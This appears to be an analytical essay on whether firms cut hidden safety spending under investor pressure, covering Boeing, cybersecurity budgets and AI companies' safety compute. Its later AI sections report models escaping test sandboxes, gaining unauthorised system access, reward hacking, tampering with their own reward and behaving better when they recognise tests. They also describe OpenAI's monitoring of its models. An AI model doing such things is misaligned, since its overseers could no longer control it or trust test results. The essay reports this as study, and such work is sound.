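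Some Boeing employees had raised questions about the single sensor before the crashes. The FAA could have examined the design more closely, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing staff and did not fully understand how powerful the software had become. Investors saw orders, deliveries and development costs, and a quick, simple launch improved all three.

The committee had internal documents that outsiders usually don't see. They show commercial pressure, but they do not prove that managers expected the design to kill people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, which may have been a sincere mistake. A patient owner would also have wanted to avoid losing customers to Airbus, so the pressure need not have come from the current share price.

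In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX shortly after take-off, because workers had refitted it without the four bolts that should have held it. Nobody died. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also faulted the FAA's oversight. Training and oversight are running costs that outsiders can't easily evaluate, but the finding does not establish that Boeing had neglected them to meet a financial target.

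### When safety spending holds up

Firms protect safety better when injuries soon cost them money. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between injuries and narrowly meeting a forecast was weaker in states where injuries raised insurance premiums more, and at firms that relied on government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record. It was also weaker in highly unionised industries. Unions bargain over safety and see conditions inside the plant that investors cannot. According to the UCLA article, injuries also fell after private-equity firms bought listed companies.

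When shutdowns are costly, firms have more reason to do safety work that prevents them. But if the work itself stops production, high profits can make a firm less willing to do it, as Charles and colleagues found in mines. They also found that injuries fell when mines received extra cash but an hour of mining was worth no more than before. More money seems to make mines safer as long as it doesn't make stopping work more expensive.

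Frequent small failures can alert managers and outsiders long before a disaster, but only if they have the same causes as the disaster. A reactor's unplanned shutdowns probably reveal something about how well its operator maintains it. The rate of cuts and falls at Texas City was a very poor indicator of whether the refinery would explode. According to the Arizona Daily Star, Merritt argued that process safety deserved as much scrutiny as companies give their financial controls.

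Inspection seems to work best when the inspector is independent and can stop production. Hausman thought the nuclear regulator's power to close a plant was essential to her result. Visits from a firm's own headquarters are less dependable. The UCLA article describes a 2020 study in which sites easy to reach from headquarters normally had fewer violations, but had more when managers were under pressure to meet earnings expectations. Inspectors who share the managers' concern about earnings may make matters worse.

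The nuclear industry also relies on peer review. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced engineers from other plants to examine and grade each one. Chief executives learn how their plants compare, and insurers consider the grades when they set premiums. Operators have a reason to be strict with one another, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public or the government against all of them. The reviewers can also assess the quality of maintenance, which cannot be judged from spending figures.

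Peer review and government inspection applied both to the reactors that utilities sold and to those they kept, so we cannot tell from Hausman's comparison how much either contributed to the nuclear safety record. She observed how owners responded to competition when inspectors and fellow engineers were already watching them.

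## Do firms spend too little on cybersecurity?

Cybersecurity is also hidden safety spending, and it is harder to judge than safety in factories or aircraft, because a firm may not notice that someone has broken into its systems. A standard economic model of how much a firm ought to spend comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which works out the best budget for an owner who counts only the firm's own losses. The model has no share price, so it shows what a manager would spend if she had no reason to impress investors.

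### What a patient owner would spend

The firm in the model has some information to protect, such as a list of customers. Its *vulnerability*, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm buys no further security. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z on security lowers the chance of a successful attack from v to S, and the firm chooses z to maximise

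(v − S)L − z

Gordon and Loeb assumed that every dollar spent on security reduces expected losses, but by less than the one before. A firm should therefore stop spending when the last dollar reduces expected losses by one dollar.

Suppose a retailer would lose $20 million if thieves copied its customer database. The chance of an attack this year is 80%, and the chance that an attack succeeds (the vulnerability) is 50%, so the expected loss is $8 million. These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose also that spending z million dollars on security divides the vulnerability by 1 + z/2, one of the formulas Gordon and Loeb studied. The first $2 million halves the vulnerability and cuts the expected loss by $4 million. Another $2 million would cut it by only $1.33 million more. The retailer does best by spending $2 million, or 25% of its expected loss. With this formula, the best budget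 never exceeds 25% of the expected loss.

For two broad classes of formula, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The figure is easiest to derive when each dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so that spending z leaves an expected loss of vLe^(−az). The best budget, as a share of the expected loss, is then

ln(x)/x, where x = avL

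Here x measures how well security works relative to what is at stake. If x is 1 or less, security is too ineffective to be worth buying. If x is very large, a small budget removes nearly all the risk. The share peaks at 1/e, when x equals e. At that peak, the retailer would spend $2.94 million and still expect to lose $2.94 million.

Some very exposed information isn't worth protecting. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend nothing if the information's vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. A plan to sell part of the business may be one such case, because so many people know of it that preventing a leak would cost more than it saved.

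The 37% is a ceiling, so a budget far below it does not show that a firm is neglecting security. A firm that spends 5% of its expected loss may be spending the right amount.

### Where the ceiling fails

The ceiling depends on how quickly the returns to security fall. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions but has a best budget of nearly 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, the share could come close to 100%. His examples resemble threats that a firm can remove completely at a known price. If the retailer could eliminate its $8 million expected loss only by replacing an old computer system for $7.5 million, it should spend the $7.5 million. Gordon and Loeb had warned that their result requires security without large fixed costs, and in *Investing in Cybersecurity*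 (2016) they accepted that the 37% rule does not always hold.

Attackers also respond to defences, whereas Gordon and Loeb held the chance of an attack constant. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) modelled an attacker who weighs costs and gains as the defender does. The defender's best budget was usually higher than in Gordon and Loeb's model, and could be as large as the whole potential loss. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) also found that a defender should spend more when attackers can invest in making its defences less effective.

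Gordon and Loeb left out catastrophes. They assumed that a firm is indifferent between losing $1 million for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $100 million, which is unrealistic if the larger loss would ruin it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applied their rule to controls on AI agents, and advised that an organisation spending more than about a third of the expected harm is over-insuring. That may be reasonable for an agent that issues refunds, but it is bad advice for one that could cause a catastrophe, which the original result does not cover.

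### Losses to other people

A breach also hurts customers whose details the thieves sell, and firms that depend on the breached firm. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou, 2015) adds these losses to the firm's own to work out how much the firm should spend for society's benefit. For the same classes of formula, the ceiling on spending rises by 37% of the expected losses to others.

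If other people's expected loss from a breach at the retailer is $10 million, the total expected loss is $18 million and the best budget for society is $4 million. The table compares this budget with those that the retailer's owner and a manager who cares about the share price would choose. As in the earlier safety example, the manager requires each dollar of hidden spending to save about $1.87 later. Costs are in millions of dollars and include spending and expected losses.

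| Who sets the budget | Spending | Chance of a breach | Cost to the firm | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who cares about the share price | 0.9 | 27% | 6.4 | 13.2 |
| Patient owner | 2.0 | 20% | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Someone who counts all losses | 4.0 | 13% | 6.7 | 10.0 |

With these numbers, if the manager stopped caring about the share price, that would close only about a third of the gap between her budget and the socially optimal one. The owner would refuse to close the rest, because doing so would cost the firm $0.7 million.

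A cyberattack on one firm can cause large losses to others. In 2025 an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body that assesses such attacks, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Many were suppliers with no control over the carmaker's security. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that such externalities can make it rational for a private firm to invest less than society needs.

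Courts can shift some of these losses back to the firm. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, examined legal cases to judge how much they do so. If customers could recover their full losses from the retailer, even a selfish owner would want to spend more on security.

### How companies set their budgets

Few security chiefs calculate anything like Gordon and Loeb's optimum. For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015), Moore, Dynes and Chang interviewed 40 executives, most of them heads of security at large organisations. Only a few used a numerical return on investment to set priorities. One refused to tell his board there was a 20% chance of a $20 million breach within five years, because he did not think the argument would persuade anyone.

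Compliance is a more persuasive reason for funding. Ruth, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*, interviewed 16 current and former security chiefs in the United States. One, from a regulated industry, said that senior leaders funded compliance and contractual promises first, and that a security chief who got any more money to manage risk was doing a good job. Others presented projects they wanted as compliance requirements because nobody could question those. Half thought that compliance helped security or was closely aligned with it, but one interviewee warned that a firm can be "compliant and completely hackable".

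This is roughly what we would expect if firms favour work that outsiders can check. Regulators, insurers and large customers ask for evidence of particular controls, and a firm without those controls may lose a contract. These outsiders find it much harder to judge how good the security team is. Firms hire specialists to try to break into their systems, but even a clean report can mislead outsiders. One security chief told Ruth and colleagues that the easiest way to get one is to hire incompetent testers.

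Directors may not be able to judge the work either. *Inexpert Supervision*, an interview study of boards, describes directors without security expertise who ask "How are we doing?" or whether an attack in the news could happen at their firm. Some rely on the security chief to teach them how to oversee the chief's own work. A manager who cut this budget might therefore be hiding the cut from her board as well as from investors.

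Even so, 88% of the executives outside government whom Moore and colleagues interviewed said their security budgets had grown, and the rest said they had stayed the same. When management resisted a request, it was often because it doubted that the team could hire enough people to carry out the plan. Security chiefs have good reason to complain about money, so this is fairly good evidence that large firms were not neglecting security across the board. But IBM, which sells security services, funded the study and found most of the participants. Slightly more than half of the participants also still thought their own organisation spent too little.

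Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues (2025), in *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity*, surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, the UK and the United States. Managers increasingly saw security as a competitive advantage, but their firms faced limited resources, shortages of skilled staff and cultural resistance. Larger and high-tech firms were more likely to act before problems arose.

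### Before and after a breach

Firms spend more on cybersecurity after a breach, even one at another firm. Most of the executives in Moore and colleagues' study attributed their management's support to recent attacks in the news, especially one on the health insurer Anthem. One, whose budget had nearly doubled, said he had never had a request refused and credited "the hype". After a well-known breach at a large retailer, management was ready to invest heavily and recruited a new security chief to plan the spending. Five executives said they lacked support. Their firms had not had a recent security problem and saw no reason to do more than regulators required.

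An attack on one insurer should not double the amount an unrelated company ought to spend on security, unless it reveals something new about what attackers can do. Either the old budgets were too small or the new ones were too large. The interviews don't show which, and they don't include budget records from before and after a breach, which would show how long the higher spending lasted.

Investors usually react less to data breaches than managers do. In *Much Ado about Nothing*, Richardson, Smith and Watson (2019) found that share prices fell by less than 0.3% on average when companies disclosed breaches, after adjusting for market movements. In the following years, the companies' financial results differed little from those of similar firms. One exception is Equifax, a credit-reporting company, which lost about a third of its market value within days of disclosing a huge breach in 2017.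 Its share price took about two years to recover.

If investors are right that most breaches cost a firm little, its owners may be content with a small security budget even when breaches harm customers. Because share prices react little to an ordinary breach, a manager who watches the share price also has little reason to prevent one.

These averages cover only breaches that became public, and some firms conceal theirs. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that firms disclosed with attacks that firms withheld but outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack, but by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld one was discovered. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment itself, and nobody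 can measure the attacks that stayed secret.

In late 2014, Yahoo's security staff learned that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts. Yahoo did not tell investors until September 2016, after it had agreed to sell its main business to Verizon. It then disclosed an even larger theft, and Verizon cut its price by $350 million, or about 7%. The case shows how much a buyer may care about a breach that a seller has not mentioned, though it does not prove that Yahoo kept quiet to protect the price.

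Little evidence links earnings pressure to security spending. Gordon and Loeb noted that firms record much of their security spending as an operating expense, so cutting it raises profit at once, as cutting research does. Managers therefore have both a motive and an opportunity to cut it. But the interviews and surveys do not compare security budgets at firms that just met an earnings forecast with budgets at firms that just missed it, and companies rarely publish the figures needed to do so. Researchers could instead test whether breaches become more common after a chief executive's shares vest. They would have to account for the long delay before many breaches become known, and for attackers' preference for some firms over others.

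### A year without a known breach

One of the security chiefs Ruth and colleagues interviewed asked how anyone could "quantify something that doesn't happen". He tracked his team's progress on major projects instead, which shows whether the team finished them but not whether they were the right projects.

The absence of a known breach is also ambiguous, because a firm with poor security is less likely to notice attacks. In the British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, 43% of all businesses and 74% of large ones reported a breach or attack in the previous year. Large firms probably attract more attacks, but they also have more people looking for them.

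A year with no known breach can even be a slightly bad sign. Suppose the retailer spends its $2 million well, so that it has a 20% chance of a breach and a 90% chance of noticing one if it happens. A careless competitor spends nothing and has a 40% chance of a breach, but only a 30% chance of noticing it. The careful firm then has an 18% chance of finding a breach this year, and the careless one has a 12% chance. If an investor who can't tell the two firms apart hears that one of them has had no known breach, there is about a 52% chance that it is the careless one. If she hears that one of them has found a breach, there is a 60% chance that it is the careful one.

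## What can outsiders see of AI companies' safety spending?

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research from 13 to 20 July. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations as examples of safety work.

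### What the 6% includes

Anthropic called its estimate conservative. Soni reported for Reuters that the company counted compute as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. Suppose 6% of research compute goes to projects mainly about safety, and another 10% to projects that serve both aims equally. Anthropic would report 6%, while a company that counted half of the shared projects' compute as safety would report 11%.

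The rule is hard to apply to work that serves both safety and capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. It began partly as alignment research and then helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell. A company has to decide whether a project like that leans towards safety, and the 6% depends on many such decisions. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that companies could not easily get around. They thought the boundaries were too fuzzy for a perfect classification and preferred to count doubtful work as capability.

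They also treated work that needs little compute as negligible. That makes sense for their goal of slowing AI progress by limiting compute, but it would be a mistake in a measure of safety effort. Business Today reported Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. A researcher who spends a month working out how a model might deceive its testers may use almost no compute. Safety's share of Anthropic's research salaries could therefore be very different from 6%.

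A week is also a short sample. If safety projects use the same compute every week and a large training run doubles the company's research compute, the safety share falls from 6% to 3%. A company could make its share look better by measuring between training runs. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but it chose the week, sorted the projects and did the calculation itself. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

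Those evaluators would have a difficult job. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that companies log each computing job with details that show its purpose. They thought companies could cheat a basic version of the system, but extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size may be tolerable for measuring all capability research, but Anthropic's entire safety share was only 6% of its research compute.

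Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni, Infobae and Business Today describe it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI carried out. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote more loosely that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety work.

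The first reading is probably right, since three accounts agree on it and Ghaffary's range fits it. If so, AI-driven research took at most half of Anthropic's research compute that week, because otherwise the safety projects within it would alone have exceeded 6% of the total. Safety must also have taken less than 6% of the compute for the remaining research.

### What the prospectus adds

A share of compute doesn't tell investors how much money a company spends on safety. Anthropic's draft prospectus helps only a little. Wang and Soni found no figure for safety research in it. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* reports that computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, but this appears to include the cost of running Claude for customers.

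Assuming the July week was typical, safety's 6% would have cost $537 million over the six months if all that computing had been for research, and about $270 million if half had been. Both rough estimates are large compared with Anthropic's $693 million operating loss for the same period, but an investor can't estimate the spending to within $100 million. The estimates also exclude safety researchers' salaries.

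For financial years starting after mid-December 2026, a new accounting rule will make listed companies report costs such as employee pay and depreciation separately, but it won't make them separate safety from other research either. They could still put a safety researcher's salary in the same category as that of a colleague who makes the model faster.

The October prospectus gave no safety figure, but it was preliminary and Zvi found many of its financial figures still blank, so later versions may have included one. Anthropic's directors can presumably ask for more information than shareholders receive. According to the prospectus, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board, and the trustees are supposed to include experts in AI safety.

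Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the draft did put a dollar figure, $200 million, on a commitment to study with governments how AI changes economies and societies. This work may be valuable, but it is not research into making AI systems reliable.

The prospectus also revealed that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. A delay can be one of a company's most costly safety measures, because the company may lose months of revenue from a better model. But lost revenue is not recorded as an expense, so an investor who looked only for a safety budget would miss this cost.

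### Figures from other AI companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published a comparable figure. Anthropic suggested that other companies publish similar measurements, but acknowledged that the industry has no standard method. OpenAI's closest equivalent, *Research acceleration* (2026), is mainly about how the company's researchers use AI agents.

OpenAI did publish a figure for how much compute it uses to monitor its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported it in August, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the new monitoring system, detectors that need little compute scan a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI agents.

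Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors. The article's full headline suggests that OpenAI spends a fifth of its resources on safety, but the 20% is not a share of the company's chips, budget or researchers. If the monitored activity took a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring would add only 2% to the total. Monitoring can also stop a model from doing harm without explaining why the model tried, so readers can learn little about alignment research from the figure.

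Employees sometimes reveal how a company divides its compute, but outsiders can rarely check what they say. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) drew on interviews with ten current and former OpenAI employees. Researchers at OpenAI had to apply to top executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said those not working on language models often received too little or nothing. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that long-term research still accounted for most of the company's compute. Both accounts could be true if most of the long-term research was about language models. The dispute was also about long-term research in general, a much wider category than safety.

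### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI made the industry's best-known promise about safety spending when it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superalignment, its term for aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people. It set up a team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders, and aimed to solve the problem within four years.

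Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about six people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly rejected its requests for more compute.

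Even so, no outsider could have proved that OpenAI had broken its promise. The promise covered compute secured by July 2023, and OpenAI had not published that amount. The promise also set no schedule for providing the compute. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, for example, the team was due 20 over four years. On an even schedule, it would have received about 4 units by the time it closed, ten months after the promise. But OpenAI could have planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, and then even 1 unit by that point would have been consistent with the promise. According to Fortune, even the team never got a clear rule for calculating its share.

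The promise would also have become less generous as OpenAI grew. If the company's compute had increased tenfold, the team's share would have fallen from 20% to 2%. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. This version was no longer limited to compute secured by 2023, but it let OpenAI count safety work by any team, perhaps including routine product tests. OpenAI told US senators that it had always meant the whole company.

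The departures and Fortune's report are good evidence that the team received much less than its members expected, but weaker evidence of why. Chips were scarce at the time, and OpenAI's leaders may have thought other research was a better use of them. In July 2023, outsiders could see only the announcement, so OpenAI could benefit from it, for instance by attracting researchers, whether or not it later provided the compute.

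### People, papers and ratings

Staff numbers seem easier to check than compute, but they depend on who counts as safety staff. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the number of OpenAI staff working mainly on the risks of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Outsiders could confirm the departures that people announced publicly, but they could not count those who stayed. A company could also move people to product teams where they still do some safety work.

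A record of how researchers spend their time would be more informative than a headcount. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a post on the astrangeattractor blog, recommends tracking researchers' time as one measure of how far AI is automating AI research. It also acknowledges that some measurements may be too sensitive for a company to share with anyone except governments or auditors.

Outsiders can see the safety research that companies publish. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Other researchers can judge the quality of such papers. But the number of papers doesn't show how much work went into them, since one may take a week and another a year. Companies also have good reasons not to publish research that would help attackers, and a company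 could cut its unpublished safety work without publishing fewer papers.

AI companies also usually publish a system card for a new model. The card describes the model's abilities, its safety tests and their results. Some cards include tests by outside groups, but the company chooses most of the tests and has often chosen when to publish. In 2025, Google issued the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people could use the model. That July, xAI released Grok 4 without a card, then published one in August. The law now requires some of this reporting. A system card can reveal a dangerous fault, but when it reports none, readers can't tell how hard the company looked for one.

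Outside evaluators may see much more than the public does. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and quotes METR's statement that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. METR wasn't studying safety budgets, but a report on them could have similar gaps.

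Several organisations grade AI companies on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and SaferAI, a French non-profit, published ratings in July 2025.

| Company | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
| xAI | D | 18% |
| Meta | D | 22% |

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. They disagreed about whether Google DeepMind or Meta was better, partly because SaferAI graded how companies manage risk, while the Future of Life Institute also considered things like governance and current harms. The institute's reviewers used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and they gave OpenAI credit for being the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy. But a company can publish a policy without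 spending more on safety. The ratings are useful for finding companies that lack basic safeguards, but they cannot detect a cut in a safety team's budget that leaves the published documents unchanged.

### When a better safety score isn't due to safety work

Test scores are probably the easiest evidence for an investor to follow. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined how much such scores have to do with safety. For each of dozens of language models, they combined results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score. They then compared these capability scores with the models' results on safety tests.

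More capable models did better on many of the safety tests, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite the model to repeat popular misconceptions. A model that knows more tends to avoid these mistakes even if nobody has worked on its honesty. But one common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy was only weakly related to capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more.

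A company could therefore cut its safety team, keep making its models more capable and still report better safety scores. Those scores wouldn't be evidence of safety work, though the improvement might be real, since users benefit from a model that makes fewer false statements whatever the cause.

An investor could partly correct for this by comparing each model with others of similar capability. In a hypothetical example, a company's model scores 82 on a safety test where equally capable models usually score 80, while a competitor's less capable model scores 70 where its equals usually score 60. The competitor's model has the lower score, but it beats its equals by 10 points rather than 2, which is stronger evidence of effective safety work. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers concentrate on safety tests that capability does not predict. The models they studied date from 2024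 or earlier, so the link between capability and safety scores may be stronger or weaker for today's models.

A newer problem, which Anthropic warned about in its draft prospectus, is that models can recognise tests. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the possibility of being in a test also came up more often in the trained model's written reasoning, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. The ninth edition of Stanford HAI's *AI Index report* warns more generally that measurements of AI, including its safety, are becoming less reliable.

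The table lists the main kinds of evidence about safety spending, who can see each one and who checks it.

| Evidence | Who can see it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of Anthropic's research compute in one week | Everyone | Nobody outside the company so far, though it plans to admit evaluators |
| Anthropic's total computing cost | Everyone | Auditors, at least for full years |
| A company's safety budget in dollars | Executives, and directors if they ask | No known outside check |
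| The compute OpenAI gave its superalignment team | Insiders, with partial accounts in the press | Nobody |
| Number of safety staff | Insiders, with estimates by former employees | Nobody |
| Published safety research | Everyone | Other researchers, who can judge the results but not the cost |
| System cards and safety scores | Everyone | Outside testers, for some of the tests |
| Findings from investigations inside a company | The evaluators, with a redacted version for the public | The evaluators, as far as their access allows |
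| Safety ratings | Everyone | Readers, who can compare them with public documents but not with budgets |

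## Is alignment research especially exposed to cuts?

An AI company can cut its alignment research without changing any figure it has to publish, so the cut can be hidden, as Stein's model requires. But outsiders also can't see how a company divides its research between coding and voice products. Neglect of alignment research can be harder to detect afterwards. Customers notice within months if a company neglects its coding model, but a company that neglects alignment research may have models that still pass every test outsiders can run.

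The company may not notice either. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has also tested alignment methods that Claude devised, with encouraging results, but it cautioned that its evaluations were only proxies for real-world misalignment, and it did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

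In Stein's model, the manager knows exactly what a skipped project was worth. But an executive who can't tell whether an alignment team is succeeding might cut it out of honest doubt rather than to please investors, and outsiders couldn't tell which motive was behind the cut.

The benefit of alignment research also comes late, though perhaps not very late. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Amodei warned in September that an AI able to direct many agents to take over the whole internet might be only six to 12 months away. If he is right, some of the harm would come while today's executives are still in charge and own shares, which gives them a reason not to delay the research. Research on systems far more capable than today's will take longer to be useful, and a competitor will probably release its next model before anyone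 knows whether the research worked.

### What would a company gain from a cut?

The manager in Stein's model gives up investments to raise earnings, but investors in AI companies seem to care more about growth and the quality of the latest model. Zvi thought Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth of 45% in three months was disappointing, and estimated from prediction markets that the news had lowered the company's value by about 4%. He linked the slowdown partly to competitors' models. At a value of $1.75 trillion, 4% is $70 billion, whereas the compute for Anthropic's safety research may have cost about $270 million over six months.

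Anthropic also has ample cash, so it has little need to save on safety salaries. A cut would help it more by freeing chips, skilled researchers and time for the next model.

Some of these resources are more tempting to take than others. Suppose a hypothetical company uses 6% of its research compute for safety, as Anthropic estimated for one week, and then halves that share. Compute for everything else rises from 94 units to 97, so a 100-day training run takes about 97 days. If the company instead cuts pre-release testing from six weeks to one, it can start selling the model five weeks earlier. In this example, testing time is much more exposed to cuts than research compute. Moving the best alignment researchers to product work might gain more than three days, but it is hard to say how much more.

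The people who decide must also care about growth and capability. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complained that public shareholders will have no voice in running the company. That should make its founders less anxious about the share price than most executives, but they still need revenue to meet the company's spending commitments. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has promised to buy at least $114.5 billion of computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft, and must pay for most of it even if it goes unused.

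The founders would want revenue to pay these bills even if no investor were watching, so this motive is not signal-jamming. It could still draw people and chips away from alignment research.

### Three kinds of safety work

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides the company's safety goals into security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Grouping the work by who would notice a cut is more useful for judging which work is most exposed.

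Customers would notice some cuts to alignment research. During reinforcement learning, a company gives a model practice tasks and rewards it for good results. The model may learn *reward hacking*, earning the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug. Customers don't want to pay for a coding model that cheats, so the company has a commercial reason to prevent reward hacking.

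Other work is checked by regulators, by large customers or under a company's own release rules. In 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Its policy barred it from releasing such a model without those protections. The company argued that this rule gave it an economic incentive to build safeguards in time, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. The rule was voluntary, though, and Anthropic judged its own compliance.

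Long-range alignment research neither improves the current product nor satisfies anyone's checklist. An example is research on how to tell whether a model much more capable than its testers is deceiving them. The table compares the three kinds.

| | Work that makes products reliable | Work that others check | Long-range alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see the amount? | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
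| Can they judge the quality? | Yes, by using the product | Partly, through tests and audits | Hardly at all, and the company may struggle too |
| When does it pay off? | Within months, in sales | When the company wants to release a model or win a contract | Perhaps after years, mostly as averted harm |
| What would a cut gain? | Little, because the product gets worse | An earlier release or fewer blocked users, if nobody objects | Some compute and some skilled researchers |

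Long-range alignment research best fits the conditions that outsiders can't observe the spending and that its benefits come late, but cutting pre-release testing offers a bigger immediate gain. A company under pressure might therefore cut testing first, especially tests that nobody outside the company has asked for.

Safeguards can also reduce revenue directly. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion of about $33 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. A company that investigated such customers a little more slowly would report higher revenue, and few outsiders would know why.

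Commercial work and alignment research overlap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real practice environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Preventing such reward hacking makes a product more reliable, and the experiment suggests it may also prevent much more dangerous behaviour. To the extent that it does, customers who pay for a reliable product also fund some alignment work without knowing it.

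### Shortened testing at OpenAI

The closest match to the model's predictions comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) cites eight people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compared this with the six months that testers had for GPT-4 in 2023, and quoted a current tester who said it was time to be more cautious.

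Outsiders could not see how long testing took until people involved told a newspaper. Shorter testing also brought forward a release that customers and investors would see, while OpenAI was competing with Google, Meta and xAI. One would expect this if testing time is the easiest thing to cut.

But the number of days is a poor measure of testing quality. Automated tests may cover in a week what once took a month, and GPT-4 may have needed unusually long testing because it was such a large advance. The report doesn't give the number of faults testers found or missed. OpenAI might also have hurried to keep its customers, without considering how investors would value it. The report is fairly good evidence that competition shortened hidden safety work, and weaker evidence that signal-jamming did.

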